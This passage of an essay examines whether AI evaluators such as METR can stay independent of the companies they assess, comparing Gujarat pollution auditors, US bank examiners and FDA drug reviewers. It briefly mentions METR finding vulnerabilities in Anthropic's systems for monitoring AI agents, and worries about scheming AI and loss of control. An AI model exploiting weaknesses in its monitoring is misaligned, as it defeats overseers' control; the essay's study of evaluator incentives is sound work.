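METR's dependence on future access is much harder to avoid. In its October announcement, Anthropic said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to meeting the financial part than the operational part, because it can't study Anthropic's internal models without Anthropic's help.

An evaluator could soften a report for selfless reasons. Suppose publishing one embarrassing detail would do the public 1 unit of good, while continued access is worth 100 units because it might reveal dangers later. If the evaluator thinks publishing would raise the chance of losing access by 2 percentage points, the expected loss is 2 units, so it leaves the detail out. If the true increase is only half a point, the expected loss is half a unit, and it should have published. But an evaluator that always omits such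 details never learns how much criticism the company would tolerate.

METR has partly tested this tolerance. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October it published similar findings about OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR more access after the March report, and OpenAI signed its new agreement less than a month after the October findings. So criticism doesn't automatically end the relationship. However, a company benefits from learning about a weakness it can fix, and it would lose far more if METR said a finished model was too dangerous to release.

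One reader commented under METR's post about the pilot that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in early 2026, when a company could leave without anyone knowing. Anthropic has since publicly promised outside evaluation, including by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. If Anthropic expelled METR now, it would have to explain why.

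Anthropic can reduce its dependence on METR by working with other evaluators. It already uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators could bring more expertise and a wider range of opinions. But if Anthropic decides who stays, it could gradually replace critical evaluators with milder ones, without asking anyone to change a report.

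### Friends, colleagues and future employers

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges, who quotes this statement, argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had dated or lived with someone they were auditing. Gyges also objects to the close relationships between senior people. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and several prominent METR employees previously held senior roles at Coefficient Giving.

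METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Its policy tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This is a sensible test, but it relies on METR's own staff to predict how an outsider would react. People in the experiments generally saw less bias in themselves than in others, so the staff may expect outsiders to be more forgiving than they would be. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would let an actual outsider make the judgment.

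*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Bak-Coleman writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, a forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their evaluators had similar links.

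Some of the links in this network are between evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI now uses both organisations as evaluators. This link does not give either organisation a reason to favour OpenAI, but if they agree about a model, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

Evaluators may also hope to work for a developer later. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, which makes moving to a developer less tempting, although developers can also offer shares. Some people move from developers to evaluators, as Benton and Engels did when they joined METR. Former employees may be lenient toward old friends, or harsher than other evaluators if they left because the company disappointed them.

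Embedding evaluators in a company is likely to strengthen these ties. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, so the six working at Anthropic, alongside the people whose work they judge, would be roughly one in six. In Moore's experiments, meeting the client did not clearly increase the agents' bias, but those meetings were brief, so they are weak evidence about the effect of sharing an office for months.

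### Shared beliefs about AI risk

Some critics worry more about evaluators' beliefs than about their friendships. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. METR describes its mission as publishing evidence that helps the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, and it says that humanity could lose control of AI.

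Many people at developers, including Hubinger, share this fear. These shared beliefs probably come mostly from selection, since people who dismiss the danger have little reason to join METR or a company's safety team. Shared beliefs would make an evaluator less useful even if working there changed nobody's mind, because an evaluator that shares a developer's assumptions will tend to make the same mistakes.

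Suppose the developer and the evaluator each miss a certain danger 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. But if half of each side's misses come from a shared assumption, so that both are bound to miss the danger in 10% of cases, they both miss it about 11% of the time, nearly three times as often. For example, two teams that expect danger to come from a scheming AI system might both pay too little attention to ordinary software failures.

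Beliefs that evaluators share with the companies they assess may be correct. Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a "crank" claim, so he would see agreement on it as a shared error. Someone who takes the danger seriously would see it as a sign that both groups understand the subject. An evaluator that employed some capable sceptics would be more convincing to people with either view.

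### The evaluators' replies

After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum pointed to AEF-1, the Forum's published conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman replied that AEF-1 overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, is lenient about friends and family, and can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. AEF-1 is strongest on payment and direct employment, which a rule can define, but evaluators who agree to it still depend on companies for access.

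Gyges was responding mainly to Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges points out that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers. But METR had already warned people not to mistake its early work for an audit, and Cotra, speaking personally, made a similar point about the whole field in September. Both hold that evaluators can produce useful evidence without enforcement powers. This is a good answer to the charge that METR pretends to be a regulator, but it does not show that METR's judgement is unaffected by the company it studies.

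### Leniency and alarm

Future access and friendships give METR reasons to be lenient. But its donors and its staff's beliefs probably push it towards alarm, since it would struggle to raise another $71 million if it concluded that advanced AI posed little danger.

The pressures toward alarm and leniency need not cancel out, because alarm would mostly affect what METR says about AI in general, while leniency would mostly affect what it says about companies that give it access. METR could therefore overestimate the danger from the industry and still be too gentle with Anthropic. The pilot report fits this pattern because it assessed the industry as a whole and avoided comparing companies, though METR might have done this only to protect confidential information.

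METR wrote its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' cooperation, so they could be compared with its reports on companies that did cooperate. If METR is harsher when it has no relationship to protect, it should criticize the uncooperative developers more firmly on similar evidence. But METR also had less information about their models and could not ask them to explain odd results, so a difference in tone might come from those limits instead.

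METR could instead remove the names from a file of evidence about an Anthropic model and ask all its staff for private probability estimates. This would show whether the six people embedded at Anthropic were more reassured than their colleagues, provided that nobody recognised the model. But with only six people in one group and 29 in the other, METR could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which is larger than any effect in the experiments on litigants, auditors and forensic experts. Several evaluators would have to pool their results to detect a more realistic effect.

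## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has tested whether AI evaluators would report differently if developers had no say in choosing or paying them. Economists have run that test on pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed how auditors were hired, paid and checked at about half of 473 industrial plants. Independent teams then remeasured some of the same emissions, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

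### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers took the state government to court for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the experiment. Gujarat's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send their findings to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

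The court tried to keep the auditors honest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a certificate that they had to renew every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

These rules did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. The board expected the reports to be wrong and gave them little attention. Companies then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board was not acting on them.

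### Four changes to the auditors' incentives

Just before the 2009 audit season, the researchers took a provisional list of 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly assigned half to a reformed system. They then removed the plants in both groups that turned out not to need an audit. This left 233 plants in the reformed system and 240 in the old one for the two years of the experiment.

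In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor from the firms that had volunteered. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund raised for the study. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

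Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise measurements at a sample of plants in the old system. The researchers did not pass these results to the board or use them to set anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at 408 of the 473 plants, including plants that had never filed an audit report.

### Readings just under the legal limit

The legal limit for airborne particles from a plant's boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit, most with readings just below it. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded it.

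| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit but the colleges' readings did not, which suggests that auditors were lying. The cluster alone would not prove this, because plants might have spent just enough on filters to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found, probably because inventing a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one.

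The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31 points. Around three in ten plants in each group filed no report in a typical year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between plants that did and did not file, the reduction was still large, at 19 points. The auditors had not become completely honest, however, since they placed far more plants just under the particle limit than the colleges did.

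Plants responded by polluting less. In the final survey, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. This result is less certain than the improvement in reporting. Its confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

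The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit.

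### The same firms under both systems

More honest firms joining the reformed system cannot explain why the reports improved, because the same firms reported differently under the two systems. Nine of 42 audit firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second worked under both systems at the same time, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system, compared with a difference of 15 points across all firms.

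The comparison follows firms rather than individual people, so a firm with several teams could have sent its most careful one to the plants where the colleges might check. The within-firm result was also less clear in the smaller sample where the researchers could subtract the colleges' readings from the auditors'. The difference was in the same direction, but one that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the reform had no effect. Even so, the same firms most likely behaved differently because their incentives had changed.

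The Gujarat experiment does not show that the auditors' private beliefs changed. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking it knows it is invented, so the old system mainly produced deliberate false reports. In Moore's experiments, by contrast, the agents' private estimates stayed biased even when they could earn money for accuracy. Random assignment and central payment might also reduce that kind of bias by weakening an auditor's loyalty to a client. The Gujarat experiment is a poor test of this because a pollution reading leaves little room for sincere misjudgement.

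### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Testing every combination of the four changes would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which would have been too small for clear results.

They also expected the changes to depend on one another. A fixed fee would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment would prevent that choice, but without repeat measurements a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor. With repeat measurements alone, auditors would still have a reason to please the plants that might rehire them.

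The timing of the accuracy bonus gives some evidence that it raised reported pollution. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports from the other plants showed no such jump. But the researchers had also shown auditors how the bonus formula scored their first-year readings, and the number of firms working in the reformed system had risen from 18 to 27. Either change could account for part of the jump.

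Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat measurements mattered too. Late in the experiment, firms whose reading at one plant in the old system had recently been checked became more accurate at other such plants, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might check those as well.

A simple calculation shows why checks could be essential. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. If q is the chance of being caught and L is what the auditor would then lose, honesty pays only when

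q × L > 26,000.

With a one in five chance of being caught, L must be more than 130,000 rupees. With a one in 100 chance, it must be more than 2.6 million rupees, nearly four times the 675,000 rupees a team could earn in a year from 15 audits at the study's fee. Only an enormous fee could make up for such weak checks.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission and did not start until January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would be double-checked. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were reviewing the reports themselves and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. A former official said the board had adopted only the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie thought a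 shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might be responsible.

Random assignment has lasted better. Since 2015, software has matched auditors with plants, so neither plants nor officials can choose the auditor, and plants pay a fixed price. Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) records the board's order to allot auditors for 2020–21 "through randomization". No published study appears to have compared the auditors' readings with repeat measurements since the reform became permanent. The reports may still be more accurate than they were before 2009, but the experiment reduced false reports by 80% using checks that Gujarat did not keep.

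Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but did not adopt it. Unlike Gujarat, those states had no existing system of outside audits to change. India's national government issued Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, the rules assign auditors at random and bar them from projects where they have financial, family or past consulting ties. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country will also need pooled fees and repeat audits, because auditors become lenient when their income depends on satisfied clients.

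### Random inspections worked less well

Randomness was less useful when the same economists applied it to the board's own inspections. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment in which they randomly chose 481 of 960 plants for extra visits. Each of the 481 was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The board's inspectors could not decide which of them received the extra visits.

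*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance rose only slightly even though the total number of inspections more than doubled. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. The economists estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the result on compliance.

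The two experiments are compatible. Randomly assigning auditors prevents plants from choosing lenient ones, whereas randomly assigning inspections prevents the regulator from targeting the plants it suspects pollute most. This suggests that AI developers should not choose their evaluators, but evaluators should be free to choose what they investigate. METR's first agreement with OpenAI restricts that freedom by limiting METR to one training run.

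### Repeating an AI assessment

A second team could repeat much of an AI assessment, as the colleges repeated the pollution readings. It could run the same capability test on the same model, recount security incidents, or confirm that a company monitors all the AI agents it claims to monitor. It might also catch errors like the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a negative. If an evaluator did not know which results the second team would check, it would have reason to be careful with all of them. However, the developer would have to give both teams access, and a test result can change if the developer updates the model between tests.

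Researchers could also look for clusters of results just below the thresholds that trigger stricter safety rules. Anthropic's estimate that AI had sped up its research by a factor of just under two is one such result, but one case isn't enough to establish a pattern. Even if researchers found a clear cluster, they would need repeat measurements to explain it, as they did in Gujarat.

Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could all take the same standard measurements, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and they specialise in different risks. An evaluator may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, although longer assignments would also give them more time to become friendly with the client.

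A second team can also re-estimate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, but the result is another opinion, not a measurement. Paying assessors for accuracy, judged against that second estimate, could make their assessments worse. Suppose an assessor states a probability q, a second team later states r, and the assessor's bonus is reduced by (q − r)². An assessor who believes the risk is 5% but is sure the second team will say 1% earns the most by also saying 1%. The bonus in Gujarat encouraged auditors to report the truth because r was a physical measurement, but here it would encourage assessors to report whatever they expected their colleagues to say.

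## Bank supervisors and drug reviewers

The pollution auditors in Gujarat were private firms that needed plants to rehire them. Government officials don't need clients in that way, but American bank supervisors have still judged the same banks differently depending on which agency employed them.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

A US bank can get its charter, or licence to operate, from the national government or from a state. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Examiners visit the bank, review its loans and meet its managers, then rate it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Bankers call the rating CAMELS, after its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market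 risk. A 1 or 2 means few concerns. A worse rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and count against it when it wants to merge or open branches.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares state and federal examiners at the same banks. Comparing state-chartered banks with national ones would reveal little about their examiners, because a risky bank may choose the charter with the more lenient supervisor. To reduce paperwork, a 1994 law let state and federal examiners take turns at healthy state-chartered banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Because a bank's condition did not determine whose turn it was, if ratings regularly worsened under one agency and recovered under the other, the difference had to come from the agencies. Economists call this a natural experiment, because a rule made for another purpose takes the place of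 random assignment by a researcher.

Across about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners gave ratings that were on average 0.095 points worse than those of state examiners (95% confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.12), equivalent to rating about one bank in ten a full point worse. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating moved back and forth as state examiners partly reversed the changes federal examiners had made a year or so earlier.

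The gap was widest for management quality (0.119 points), where examiners have the most discretion, and narrowest for liquidity, or how easily a bank can raise cash (0.057). The forensic experts' scores followed the same pattern.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), which represents the state officials, objected to an earlier version of the study because the examinations were not independent. State and federal examiners share information and often discuss a rating before either agency issues it. But discussion should bring ratings closer together, so it can't easily explain a persistent gap. CSBS also said, more convincingly, that the harsher rating is not necessarily the right one. State examiners may understand local conditions that a federal examiner misses.

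### Whether the stricter examiners were right

Later bank failures give some support to the federal examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider in states where the failure rate was one standard deviation higher. At individual banks, a history of harsher federal than state ratings also predicted that the bank would become a "problem bank". However, a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5, so that outcome partly depends on the examiners whose accuracy is in question. Failures are a more independent measure, but a third factor, such as a weak economy, may have made banks more fragile and examiners more lenient in some states. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that leniency caused the failures, and that an economy with no troubled banks might be taking too few risks.

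Banks also reported slightly more bad loans, held slightly more capital and made slightly less profit while a federal agency was in charge. Loans at least 90 days overdue or no longer earning interest rose by about 0.04 percentage points, from an average of 1.16% of all loans. Lending grew at about the same rate under both agencies, so the stricter supervision doesn't seem to have cut off credit, at least in the short run.

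Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal examination, which suggests they knew which examiners were tougher. If they were trying to look healthier, the true difference between the agencies was larger than 0.095 points.

### Local jobs, training and careers in banking

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations by looking at where and when the gap was widest. The local economy mattered most. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher. A downgrade can force a bank to cut lending or merge with an outsider, and state officials have more reason than federal ones to worry about losing local jobs as a result.

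That could be a difference in decision thresholds rather than beliefs. A state examiner might agree with the federal examiner about how weak a bank is, but conclude that downgrading it during a recession would do more harm than good. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Resources had a smaller effect. State examiners were closer to federal ones where states spent more of their budgets on training and had more experienced staff, although neither result was statistically strong. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Where training matters, the gap reflects ability, and changing an examiner's employer would not remove it.

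The third explanation was that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for one. The researchers collected former state examiners' CVs from a networking website and calculated what share had moved into the financial industry. States where a larger share had moved had stricter examiners, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers interpret this to mean that banks hire good examiners, who find more problems.

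This counts against the simplest version of the theory, but it does not show that job prospects are harmless. If one number measures both skill and temptation, the benefits of skill could hide the damage done by temptation. Hopes of a banking career might also make some examiners stricter, if being thorough impresses future employers. The 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* listed industry capture, in which regulators come to serve the businesses they regulate, as a partial explanation, but the 2013 version found no support for it.

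State supervisors do have something like clients. Banks pay them fees in proportion to their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge state banks nothing for examinations. Compared with federal examiners, state examiners were more lenient towards larger banks. The fees could explain this, but so could the fact that large banks employ more local people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch charters.

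The study shows that a bank's rating depends on which agency gives it, which is what matters to a bank or a depositor. But the agencies choose their own staff, so part of the gap could come from differences in who they hire.

### Examiners who work inside the banks

Federal examiners could also be lenient. In November 2008 the FDIC's board discussed rescuing Citigroup, which was close to running out of cash. According to minutes that CSBS quotes, the bank's federal supervisor still rated its liquidity 3 out of 5. When the FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, asked how that was possible, the head of the supervising agency said the rating anticipated the effect of the rescue. CSBS had an obvious interest in publicizing federal leniency, but the exchange suggests that an agency that is tough on small banks can be lenient with very large ones.

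Supervisors station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. These examiners learn far more than they could on a yearly visit, but they also see the bank's staff every day. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors had missed the coming financial crisis. Beim and his team interviewed dozens of employees for a report that was meant to stay secret.

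According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their managers, who watered down findings until everyone could agree on them. Some employees thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had therefore looked for problems less aggressively. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

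The employees were recalling events after a disaster, when people look for someone to blame, and Beim had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere. But the employees' comments are more credible because they were criticising their own institution and expected their comments to stay confidential.

### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Beim advised the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up, even if some proved disruptive. In October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed dismissed her, seven months after hiring her.

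One dispute was over whether Goldman had a conflict-of-interest policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance, which calls for a policy covering the whole firm. Segarra concluded that it did not. A Goldman executive had told examiners that there was "no one policy per se". Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, pointed to a section on conflicts in the firm's code of conduct and pressed Segarra to change her conclusion. She refused, but said her superiors could overrule her after she submitted it. Silva dismissed her a week later.

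The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra purely for her performance, and it rejected the allegations about its integrity. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and noted that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. A judge threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether her claims were true. In the recordings, she sometimes interrupted people and could be blunt, which supports some of her colleagues' complaints about her manner. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that Goldman's code of conduct would not count as a policy under the Federal Reserve's guidance, so she was probably right on that narrower question.

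The recordings show reluctance to act more clearly than sincere bias in Goldman's favour. Silva was often suspicious of the firm. In January 2012, Goldman agreed to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which made Santander's finances look stronger. Silva privately called the deal "legal but shady" and said the New York Fed's general counsel had restrained him because the institution lacked the power to stop it. He later told Segarra that his superiors had stopped taking him seriously after he called the deal fraudulent. He wanted her to say that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and had to improve it dramatically, because he expected to lose the argument if she said Goldman had no policy.

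Silva and Segarra both thought Goldman had a problem, but Silva had learned to state it in a form the New York Fed would accept. An evaluator that sees only the official finding would not know this.

Another examiner on the team worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from volunteering information about future deals. METR has a similar concern about AI companies and more reason for it, because banks are legally required to give the New York Fed the information it asks for.

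### Rotation and other remedies

Dudley defended the New York Fed before a Senate subcommittee in November 2014. In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2014), he described several ways of keeping examiners from growing too close to a bank:

- Examiners move to another bank after three to five years.
- They spend more time at headquarters and less at the bank.
- Teams review the same issue at several banks at once, so that an unusually gentle assessment stands out.
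- A national committee makes the most important decisions about the largest banks. The New York Fed has only three of its 16 members.
- Managers assess examiners partly on their willingness to share their views.

When a supervisor rotates examiners, it loses some of their knowledge of a complicated bank, and rotating them after three years may be too late to prevent capture. One supervisor saw capture set in within three weeks. If that is typical, an examiner would spend nearly all of a posting under its influence. Gujarat also limited audit firms to three consecutive years at a plant, and false reports were still common. Reviews across banks look more promising because they don't require examiners to notice their own bias, but they would not help if examiners were equally deferential at every bank.

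As evidence of toughness, Dudley cited 36 public enforcement actions since 2009 and the Federal Reserve's rejection of five out of 30 large banks' capital plans that year. He also argued that stronger banks were a good measure of better supervision. But new laws had forced banks to hold more capital, which would have made them stronger even if examiners had remained deferential. The Federal Reserve evidently thought the question was still open, because Fortune's *Stung by criticism, Fed will review how it supervises large banks* (2014) reported that it would soon review whether it was too close to the banks.

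There is some evidence that frequent contact improves supervision. Before the 1994 law, most state-chartered banks faced federal examiners at every examination. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks before and after the state-chartered banks began alternating between federal and state examiners. Once federal examiners came half as often, the state-chartered banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the national banks, and their reported bad loans fell by 0.15 percentage points as a share of total lending. The simpler explanation is that fewer problems came to light because federal examiners visited less often, though the banks may have become healthier.

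That is an argument for regular visits by a strict examiner, but it has little bearing on whether examiners should be stationed at the bank permanently. Beim had recommended continuous monitoring to the New York Fed in 1997, long before he reported on its deference. The two recommendations are consistent, because supervisors can have continuous access to a bank's information without the same people sitting among its staff for years.

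### Blame for approving a drug

A bank examiner can avoid an immediate, visible loss by postponing a downgrade, whereas a drug regulator risks a visible loss by approving a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a useless or harmful drug, or by rejecting or delaying one that works. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA suffers much more for the first mistake. Journalists can find people whom a bad drug killed, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. The Mercatus Center likewise argues that fear of criticism makes the FDA too cautious.

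Both organisations favour lighter regulation. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but it establishes only that officials have a reason to be too cautious. To show that officials are too cautious, someone has to work out how cautious the FDA should be.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the approval standard that would minimise the total expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. They used US data on how much harm each disease does to estimate the harm of rejecting a good treatment for it. In a working-paper version of the analysis, the best standard for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy, would let a useless drug pass 27.9% of the time. For prostate cancer, which kills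 a smaller share of patients, the best standard was stricter than 2.5%.

A simplified example with invented losses shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 50 work, in trials large enough to detect 80% of the working drugs under the 2.5% standard. On average, regulators using that standard would approve 1.25 useless drugs (50 × 2.5%) and reject ten working ones (50 × 20%). If test results follow a bell curve, the same method gives the effect of a looser or tighter standard.

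In a hypothetical example, rejecting a good drug for a fatal disease does 10 units of harm, and approving a useless one does 1. For a milder disease, the two values are reversed.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Total loss, fatal disease | Total loss, milder disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 0.7 | 14.1 | 142 | 21 |
| 2.5% | 1.3 | 10.0 | 101 | 23 |
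| 27.9% | 14.0 | 0.7 | 21 | 140 |

For the fatal disease, the loosest standard cuts the loss by about four-fifths compared with the usual one. It approves about 13 more useless drugs but also nine more good ones, each of which matters ten times as much. For the milder disease, the same change would multiply the loss by six. In this example, the 2.5% standard is best only if approving a useless drug is about five times as bad as rejecting a good one.

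The prostate cancer result does not fit well with the theory that blame makes the FDA too cautious. If fear of blame raised the FDA's standards for all diseases, the 2.5% standard should also be too strict for prostate cancer, but the analysis found it too lenient. Using one conventional standard for very different diseases would explain both results.

### A reason for strictness besides blame

The analysis also takes the supply of drugs as given, although a looser standard would change which drugs companies test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) considers a company that pays C for a trial and earns R if the FDA approves the drug. If a useless drug passes with probability α, testing it is profitable whenever

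α × R > C.

Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $500 million. If a useless drug has the usual 2.5% chance of passing, the expected revenue from testing it is $12.5 million, less than the cost of the trial, so a company has no financial reason to run one. At 27.9%, the expected revenue is $139.5 million, and the company might flood the FDA with useless drugs. The paper recommends setting that chance, α, at roughly C/4R, where C is the cost of the trial and R is the value of approval. In this example, that is 2.5%. A regulator could therefore have a good reason to be stricter than Isakov and colleagues recommend, even if nobody ever blamed it for its decisions.

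The FDA has become more willing to vary its standard. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) discusses the agency's draft guidance on trials that formally combine new results with earlier evidence. In some cases, a company may use a design that could exceed the usual limit on the chance of passing an ineffective drug, if the FDA agrees in advance and the company justifies the design in other ways.

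### Cautious beliefs or a cautious threshold

Unequal blame can make an official more cautious without changing what the official believes. Suppose approving a harmful drug does the public 100 units of damage and withholding a safe one does 20. Under the earlier threshold formula, the FDA should withhold the drug if the chance of harm is above 16.7%. If the official takes full blame for harm but only a tenth of the blame for delay, the official's threshold is 2%. At a 10% chance of harm, the public would want the drug approved but the official would be safer rejecting it, even though both agree on the risk.

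Blame might also affect reviewers' beliefs by making them look harder for side effects than for benefits. Neither the decision analysis nor the argument about blame can distinguish this effect from a low threshold, because both concern only the standard the FDA applies.

The FDA could test whether its reviewers' caution comes from pessimistic beliefs or a high threshold for approval by asking them for private probability estimates and rewarding accuracy. Before each decision, a reviewer would estimate the chance that a larger trial would confirm the drug's benefit, or that doctors would report a particular serious side effect within five years. If the estimates proved accurate but reviewers still rejected drugs with good odds, their caution would come from the threshold. If drugs they gave a 60% chance of success succeeded 80% of the time, their beliefs would be too pessimistic. The main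 difficulty is that few companies run another large trial of a drug the FDA has rejected. Drugs that the FDA rejected but another country's regulator approved could provide some of the missing results.

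## Government testers of AI models

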